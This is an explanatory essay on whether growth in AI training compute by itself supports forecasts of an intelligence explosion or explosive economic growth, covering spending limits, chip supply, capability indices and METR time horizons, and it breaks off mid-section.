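# Do compute trends alone support intelligence-explosion and economic-growth scenarios?

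## The claims and the terms needed to state them

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The amount used for leading models has grown exponentially for more than a decade. Some writers expect this growth to lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress happen in months. Some expect the world economy to grow ten times as fast as it does now. Charts of rising compute often accompany both forecasts. How much can these charts establish by themselves, and what other assumptions does each forecast need?

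### Compute, efficiency and capability

Researchers count compute in arithmetic operations. Training compute is the number of operations used to make a model, inference compute is the number used to run it afterwards, and experimental compute is the number used to test research ideas. Price-performance is the number of operations that a dollar buys. A developer's compute is its budget multiplied by price-performance, so a compute trend reflects both bigger spending and better chips. For example, if the budget triples and each dollar buys a third more, compute quadruples. Spending can stop growing while chips continue to improve.

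Better algorithms also let the same chips train more capable models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so A doubles when the same result needs half the compute. One of the paper's examples is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, equivalent to A doubling about every nine months.

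Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by A. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that A has roughly tripled each year. If training compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. This figure is uncertain because estimates of A vary a good deal.

Effective compute is still an input. Capability is what a model can do, and it has no agreed unit. Two common measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The research group Epoch AI builds the ECI by putting many benchmarks on a single scale. The time horizon, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

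More efficiency lets a developer run more copies of a system, but more copies may be worth less than a better system. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises a standard way of modelling AI research for treating extra copies and better systems as interchangeable. That approach implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible, with good reason.

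### Shapes of growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and therefore a constant doubling time. For example, training compute that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months. Growth is superexponential only if the percentage rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

How quickly the doubling times shrink makes an enormous difference. The table compares three quantities whose first doubling takes eight years.

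| Successive doubling times (years) | 4 doublings (16-fold) | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 100 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant: 8, 8, 8, 8 ... | year 32 | year 80 | year 800 |
| Shrinking as 8/n: 8, 4, 2.7, 2 ... | year 16.7 | year 23.4 | year 41.5 |
| Halving: 8, 4, 2, 1 ... | year 15 | year 15.98 | just before year 16 |

The halving series adds up to 16 years, so infinitely many doublings happen before year 16. With a starting value of 1, the quantity after t years is A = 16/(16 − t). This curve is a hyperbola, so the growth is called hyperbolic. Its speed is dA/dt = A²/16, so the speed quadruples whenever A doubles. More generally, an equation of the form dA/dt = kAᵖ gives exponential growth when p is 1 and hyperbolic growth when p is above 1.

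In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave a reason why each doubling of computer speed might take half as long as the last. If AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and run on those computers, then each doubling also makes them work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the whole infinite series is over by year 4.

A finite-time singularity is a date at which an equation yields infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord treats the date as a point before which the equation must stop describing the world, much as physicists treat singularities in their own models. The equation can still predict well for many doublings before it fails. Ord also stresses that superexponential growth need not have a singularity. In the middle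 row of the table, for example, the doubling times shrink forever but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date.

### What would explode

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965 for what he thought would follow once machines could design better machines. Later writers use it for different claims. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for AI speeding up AI progress so much that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. They work mainly with "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even though inputs from outside the loop of AI improving AI, such as human researchers and training compute, have stopped growing.

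A worked example from Chan and colleagues illustrates self-sustaining acceleration, a large speed-up and a singularity. It assumes that AI already does all AI research and that neither compute nor data is a bottleneck. Algorithmic efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the acceleration is self-sustaining from the start. The large speed-up comes after nine doublings, about 17 months in, when progress is more than ten times as fast as at the beginning. If the doublings continued forever, infinitely many would fit within roughly 19 months, which is the singularity.

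If each doubling of efficiency took 99% as long as the one before, rather than 76%, the acceleration would still be self-sustaining and would still lead mathematically to a singularity. But progress would take about 34 years to become ten times as fast. By then efficiency would have doubled about 229 times, an improvement with roughly 69 digits, and physical limits would have ended the process long before. Showing that acceleration is self-sustaining is therefore far from enough to establish an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. They treat it as necessary but not sufficient for the explosion that concerns them.

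They focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data alone drive progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. They do so partly because an improved AI system can return to research almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. This scenario is hard to argue for from compute trends, because it holds compute constant. Past growth in compute may have made AI systems capable of research, but from then on the feedback loop of AI improving AI has to run without more compute.

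Explosive economic growth means growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. The threshold comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021). The world economy doubles in 23 years at 3% annual growth, but at 30% it doubles in a little over two and a half years and is almost fourteen times as large after a decade.

Most economists' forecasts are far below this. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, notes that even 7% annual growth would double an economy every decade. The forecasts he collects range from Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's estimate of an extra 0.1 percentage points a year to Epoch AI's suggestion that growth could exceed 20% once certain preconditions hold. In the modest scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI adds less than half a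 percentage point to growth by 2030.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses "explosive" differently, for any superexponential growth. By that definition, an economy that grows by 2% one year, 2.1% the next and 2.2% the year after is growing explosively, though its growth rate is far below 30%. Steady growth of 35% a year is above the threshold but doesn't count, because it is only exponential. Below, "explosive growth" always refers to the 30% threshold.

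### Elasticities

Arguments about both scenarios depend on how strongly outputs respond to inputs. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If a laboratory quadruples its experimental compute and gets twice as many useful results, the elasticity is ½, because 4^½ = 2.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose machines K and workers L have equal weight in an economy, so that output is (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ. One unit of each produces one unit of output. If the number of machines grows 100-fold while the number of workers stays fixed, output rises to 1.98 when σ is ½. Another 100-fold increase in machines raises it to just under its ceiling of 2. When σ is 2, the same two increases raise output to 30 and then to about 2,550. At σ = 1, the borderline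 case, the figures are 10 and 100. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output however plentiful the other becomes.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the current elasticity of substitution between machines and human labour, σ, at no more than 1. They add that machines are an accumulable input, meaning that an economy can increase its stock of them by investing its output, while labour is not. Their central question about AI and growth is therefore whether AI will push σ above 1.

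### Either explosion without the other

An intelligence explosion could happen without unusual economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that produce economic output, and the feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI systems might become very good at speeding up training code, where a computer can check the result in minutes, but improve slowly at work with scarcer data or slower feedback. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate without a similar acceleration in output. Even if AI surpasses people generally, slow experiments, the need for new supply chains, and regulation may limit growth, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

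Explosive growth does not require AI that improves itself. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Suppose a machine produces enough in a year to make one more machine, people reinvest 40% of output, and 10% of machines wear out annually. The stock of machines grows by 30% a year, and in time so does output, even if the machines never improve. Automating research alone may not be enough to transform growth. The two processes can also reinforce each other. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, research in one sector raises productivity in others, and higher output funds more research.

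### An argument with gaps

The simplest argument from trends is that compute will keep growing exponentially, so AI progress or economic output will explode. The premise is itself a forecast, and even if it is true, it does not by itself imply an explosion, in which the growth rate rises over time. If an input grows at a constant percentage rate and the elasticity of output to that input is constant, output also grows at a constant percentage rate. For growth to accelerate, something must feed back into the process or make output more responsive to the input over time.

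Getting from compute trends to an intelligence explosion or explosive economic growth requires several further claims. More compute has to produce capabilities that let AI take over research tasks from people. The returns to research effort (r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort) have to be high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Data, experimental compute and weak links (necessary tasks that improve slowly and hold back the rest) must not become severe bottlenecks. Explosive growth also requires machines to substitute for human labour across most of the economy.

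"Support" is ambiguous too. In the strongest sense, compute trends support a scenario if they entail it. They don't entail these scenarios, because any of the missing links could fail while compute kept growing.

A weaker claim is that the trends make a scenario more probable. They do this only if they are more likely to occur when the scenario is coming than when it isn't. Rapid growth in compute fits an explosive future, but it also fits a future of very useful software and 2% economic growth, so how much it raises the probability depends on what a person already believes about the links between compute and the scenario. The economic literature mostly offers conditional probabilities of this kind. Davidson judges explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a world in which AI can broadly replace human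 labour, and holds that high confidence is unwarranted even then.

Compute trends might affect only the date of full automation. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines able to do all human work are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, even if the machines never get cheaper. On that view, rapid hardware progress can bring full automation forward by decades but doesn't affect whether it ever happens. The date and the probability are easy to confuse because most forecasts have a deadline. Faster growth in compute can raise the chance of explosive growth by 2050 without changing the chance that it ever happens.

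## How fast AI computing power is growing and what pays for it

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as many. For leading language models alone, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold.

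The figures are less certain after 2024 because the leading developers disclose little about their recent models. When a developer reveals a model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and how long they ran, researchers can calculate the training compute fairly precisely. Otherwise they guess from indirect evidence. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from its benchmark scores, and it labels its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 speculative because the estimate relies partly on the model's performance. Since such estimates are based on capability, they can't serve as independent evidence that more compute produces more of it.

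Training compute hasn't always followed the trend. OpenAI had increased it about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. The news outlet Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, attributes this to a shortage of chips and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI expected a return to the trend, "though perhaps not for long".

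### The world's AI chips

Chip sales provide a second measure of growth that doesn't depend on what developers disclose about their models. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. It converts every chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, by comparing rated peak speeds, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon.

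Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly chip sales from 2022 to 2025 and found that they grew 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, sales double every seven months. This is the growth rate of new sales, but the total stock of chips eventually grows at the same rate if sales growth stays constant.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a lower estimate, that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This is compatible with the earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year, which also covers 2023, when additions grew about sixfold just after the release of ChatGPT. Extrapolated over five years, the earlier rate multiplies sales by about 390 and the newer one by about 98. The lower rate is the better guide to the near future, since 2023 was a one-off jump from a small base. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing,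 but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

### How much of the growth comes from spending

The compute in a training run depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Computing power per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

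Growth of 4.4-fold a year is about 2.1 doublings. Based on these figures, longer runs account for 0.7 of those doublings, better price-performance for 0.4, and bigger hardware budgets for the remaining 1.0. This split is approximate because the estimates cover different models and years.

Longer runs also cost more money, because they occupy the same chips for more months. If we count that added cost as spending, rising spending accounts for about four fifths of the growth in training compute. At these rates, training compute would have grown about 50-fold from 2010 to 2025 if spending per run had stayed flat, but it grew more than four billion-fold.

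*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares computing clusters. The largest training clusters of 2024 had about 100,000 H100 chips and cost $4–5 billion. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026, costing $22–28 billion. By these figures, cost grew 2.35-fold a year and price-performance 1.42-fold, so computing power grew about 3.3-fold a year. Higher spending accounted for about 70% of the doublings in computing power, even without counting longer training runs.

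Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, and the limit is near. Training for more than about nine months is a poor use of money, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If run length then stays fixed and nothing else speeds up, growth in training compute falls from 4.4-fold a year to about 2.7-fold.

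Leading developers' compute has also grown faster than the rest of the industry's because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If two companies started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have more than 80% after five years. Their compute could then grow only slightly faster than the world's stock.

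### How long spending can keep growing

Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies expect to invest $720–740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks they will likely invest a trillion dollars in 2027. Epoch AI finds that investment by these four companies and Oracle grew about 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026.

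The size of the world economy limits how long this growth can continue. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and grows by 5% a year, including inflation. The four companies' planned spending of about $730 billion is then 0.61% of world output. If spending grows by 70% a year, its share of output rises by a factor of 1.70/1.05 = 1.62 each year and reaches 10% after ln(10/0.61)/ln(1.62) = 5.8 years. The table gives the results for several growth rates.

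| Annual growth of spending | Years to 1% of world output | Years to 10% | Years to 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2.3 | 13.1 | 23.9 |
| 70% (recent trend) | 1.0 | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| 84% (latest year) | 0.9 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 208% (needed for fourfold compute growth) | 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

The last row shows an industry whose compute grows fourfold a year while price-performance improves by 30%. Its spending has to grow by a factor of 4/1.3, or about 3.1, every year. Leading developers will face this situation if they want to keep up their recent pace after taking over most of the world's chips.

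The starting figure could be too high or too low, but the dates don't move far in either case. It could be too high because only about three quarters of the big cloud companies' investment goes to AI, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). Counting only that part delays every date in the 70% row by about seven months. The figure could be too low because many other companies also buy AI chips. Epoch AI expects total AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

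AI investment can't reach 100% of world output, and even 10% would be extraordinary, because all investment, including houses, roads and factories, is only about a quarter of world output today. Growth in AI spending therefore has to slow within about a decade unless the world economy starts to grow much faster.

### Why the argument risks circularity

This means that using compute trends to prove that economic growth will accelerate can be partly circular. Someone might argue that training compute will grow more than fourfold a year until 2040, that this much compute will produce AI that can do most human work, and that the economy will therefore grow explosively. But that growth in compute is affordable only if the economy is already growing very fast by the 2030s. Epoch AI similarly argues that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's chips, fourfold growth would be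 feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

If AI investment levels off at any fixed share of world output, spending on AI grows only as fast as output. Compute's annual growth factor is then that of output multiplied by that of price-performance. If real output grows 3% a year and price-performance improves 40% a year, compute grows 1.44-fold a year. Even with explosive output growth of 30% a year, compute grows only 1.82-fold. For compute to keep growing 4.4-fold a year over the long run, world output would have to more than triple every year, which is far faster than in the explosive scenario that the extrapolation is supposed to support.

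The problem is less serious over the next few years, when AI investment can grow by taking a larger share of a normally growing economy. Revenue can pay for some of this investment. Between the end of 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold, from roughly $9 billion to over $47 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). AI companies can earn such sums partly by taking business from other firms, which need not increase world output. Investors can also provide money in advance if they expect enough revenue later. A forecast of rapid compute growth until 2028 can therefore be based on evidence about sales, contracts and credit, without assuming that the economy as a whole will grow faster.

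AI could raise output, and higher output could then pay for more AI. Proposing this feedback loop isn't circular, but its strength needs its own evidence. Past compute growth can't provide that evidence, because most of that growth came from companies and investors spending a rising share of existing wealth on chips.

### The case for a slowdown around 2029

Nesov projects that if costs keep growing at the recent rate, the largest training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible. By 2030 it would cost $770 billion, which "probably can't actually happen" unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

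Others also expect slower growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's spending projections to estimate that the company's compute will grow at close to the past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the paper's model, capability growth slows in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible constraints on compute. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that financial analysts, on average, expect the big cloud companies' investment to level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

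The analysts' 2030 forecast is weak evidence on whether spending will stop growing, because even their average estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

Some replies to Nesov concern how fast compute will grow after the slowdown. One commenter expects chipmakers' profit margins to shrink, which could cut the cost of data centres with Nvidia chips by 30–60%. Nesov answers that even a 60% saving would happen only once, and would shorten the 22-year wait for the next 2,000-fold increase by less than three years. Another commenter estimates growth from the supply of chips instead of budgets. If factories produce 30% more AI chips each year and chips of a given size become 20% faster each year, compute grows 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years instead of 22, which is still a drastic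 slowdown from the six years the previous one took.

The more important disagreement is over how soon budgets will stop growing. Evidence from 2026 suggests that Nesov's figure of $140 billion for 2028 is achievable. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so $140 billion would buy nearly four gigawatts. OpenAI expected to have more than ten gigawatts in total during 2027. The $770 billion system looks harder to achieve, because it would need about 20 gigawatts and cost more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026.

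Borrowing can postpone the financial limit on compute growth. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected debt pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

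That conclusion is reasonable for the next year or two, but it doesn't refute Nesov's argument, which concerns sums more than ten times as large. Lenders also expect Anthropic to repay them from its future revenue, so borrowing only delays the need for that revenue. Much of the credit depends on guarantees from companies that profit from selling the chips, so a fall in AI revenue could hurt the borrower and its guarantors at the same time.

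The cloud companies, too, are beginning to need outside money. Their spending has grown about 70% a year, while their cash from operations has grown 23%. Epoch AI calculated that if these trends continued, the spending of the four companies and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in during that quarter. The Decoder reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

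Investors have reacted unevenly. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The fall was partly due to slow growth in its search business. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% the same week on strong cloud growth. Investors still seem willing to pay for AI data centres, but they want to see revenue from them.

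### Chips, power and building sites

Both money and supply limit how fast computing power grows. Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, while its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. When shortages raise prices like this, spending grows faster than computing power. Memory is one constraint, and its share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. Supply can still expand quickly. The total computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

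Power use is growing more slowly than compute because newer chips do more operations per watt, but it is still growing very fast. The capacity of the data centres that OpenAI rents rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, roughly tripling each year. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about 51 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of average US electricity use. One company could conceivably secure that much, but two more years of tripling would bring the total to almost all US electricity use.

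A data centre also needs land with a grid connection and permits, which take time to obtain and which local opponents can delay. Developers can reduce this risk by building in several places at once. Anthropic's programme uses five sites, so a blocked permit at one would hold up only part of the work. Such obstacles had not stopped the largest projects by mid-2026. The record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

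## What more computing power buys in capability

More compute supports either scenario only if it makes AI systems more capable. The oldest argument that it will is based on a comparison between computers and the human brain.

### Matching the brain

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to do the work of the retina, which detects edges and motion. He multiplied this by about 75,000, the ratio of the brain's weight to the retina's, to get roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain, and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the figure at 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. If price-performance improves by 30% a year, a hundredfold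 difference between estimates shifts the predicted date by about 18 years.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked instead how much compute it would take to train a system with human abilities. The answers in Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, the number a brain performs in its first 30 years at 10¹⁵ operations a second, to about 10⁴¹, Cotra's estimate for all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra spread probability across this range, assumed that better algorithms would lower the requirement over time, and reached a median date of about 2050 for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution.

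The early forecasts were based on the premise that machines with human abilities would soon follow once researchers had as much computing power as the brain. Moravec defended this premise by arguing that AI programs had improved at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. Kurzweil thought hardware alone wouldn't be enough, and allowed until 2029 for scientists to learn the brain's methods.

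Matching the human brain's estimated computing power has not been enough to produce human-level ability. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008 and 10¹⁶ in 2011 without showing anything like human ability. Grok 4's training took about 500 times the 10²⁴ operations that Cotra estimates a human brain performs by age 30, yet METR put the model's time horizon on software tasks at under two hours.

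The premise was more accurate as a rough guide to dates. Broadly capable AI systems appeared in the 2020s, about when Moravec expected cheap hardware to match the brain. This fits a weaker claim, that some methods start to work only once researchers can try them with a great deal of compute. But that claim can't be used to predict what capabilities the next tenfold increase in compute will bring.

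### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

Comparing AI models with each other works better than comparing them with brains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. On a typical benchmark, the predicted score is 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 95% for a model three units above it. Beyond that, better models get nearly the same score. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models tested on them, the paper could place 179 models on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The fit uses no information about compute, so any relation that appears between capability and compute was not assumed in advance.

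*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the published index stretches this scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or 4.5 points for each doubling and 15 for each tenfold increase. The gain per doubling has been nearly constant over many orders of magnitude of compute.

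Exponential growth in compute therefore produces steady growth in the index. The table applies this slope to three growth rates from the previous section, assuming that algorithms don't improve.

| Situation | Annual growth of training compute | Index points gained per year | Years to gain 15 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend since 2010 | 4.4-fold | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 2.7-fold | 6.5 | 2.3 |
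| Budgets stop growing too | 1.4-fold | 2.2 | 6.8 |

Better algorithms add to these gains. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and counts the same as compute, it adds about 7 points a year. It may not count the same, because some algorithms help only at large scale.

The slope is much less certain than the shape. To separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share algorithms and data. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168 of their original units for each increase in compute by a factor of e. Judging by the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, one original unit equals roughly 24 to 29 index points, so this slope is about 4 to 5 points, well below 6.5.

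If compute adds less to capability, better algorithms must explain more of the progress. Leading models gained about 0.55 original units a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute. But the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so algorithms could account for less than a fifth of the progress or nearly all of it.

A comparison of two models from the same company shows how much algorithms can matter. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scored 2.65 on the original scale against 2.09, a difference equal to a year of progress at the usual rate. Ho and colleagues also found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Known training compute shows no matching jump, though the data are poor after 2024. The estimated change came several months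 before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues credit those models only with the later progress, which from September 2024 ran slightly ahead of the earlier trend. The speed-up is somewhat uncertain, because the same test detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

### What the index doesn't measure

The units of this scale are arbitrary, so a straight line on it, with every further 15 points taking ten times as much compute, doesn't by itself show diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues give a formula for converting their capability score C into a time horizon in minutes, exp(3.69C − 4.58). It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which scores 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, which scores 2.65. Progress that is steady in C is therefore exponential in time horizon. Cunningham and colleagues use a third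 scale, the exponential of the index, on which 1% more compute brings 6.5% more capability. None of these curves is enough to judge whether returns to compute are poor or excellent, because that depends on what models at each level can do and how much people value it.

The index doesn't list the tasks that a model scoring 150 can do and a model scoring 135 can't. It also compresses many skills into one number. Claude models do better than their overall score predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on the image benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably overrepresent mathematics and reasoning, and cover only part of the work that people pay for. Their capability scores also don't measure how fast or cheap a model is.

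There is little direct evidence on how much a gain in capability adds to economic output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, a period in which the index rose by dozens of points. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

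### How fast time horizons are growing

Time horizons are easier to relate to work. METR measures them mainly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, by fitting a curve that relates each system's success to task length.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon of AI models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, so the choice of tasks affects the estimate.

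Progress has been fast enough to surprise forecasters who follow it closely. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

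The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. For many tasks, METR has timed only a few human attempts or has estimated the human time instead of measuring it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for these uncertainties and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

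Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may have come from models passing through this easier range. Progress beyond 30 minutes has still been fast. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling about every 113 days.

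An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. METR's human testers are more like new hires than experienced staff who know a project, so they take longer. The tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. Designing such tests is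 part of AI research, so this weakness matters for an intelligence explosion as well as for the wider economy.

### What happens to time horizons if compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the growth in time horizons depends on compute. They reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, and found that compute and time horizons both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025. Since two trends can both be exponential without one causing the other, the researchers added a model of how compute might affect time horizons.

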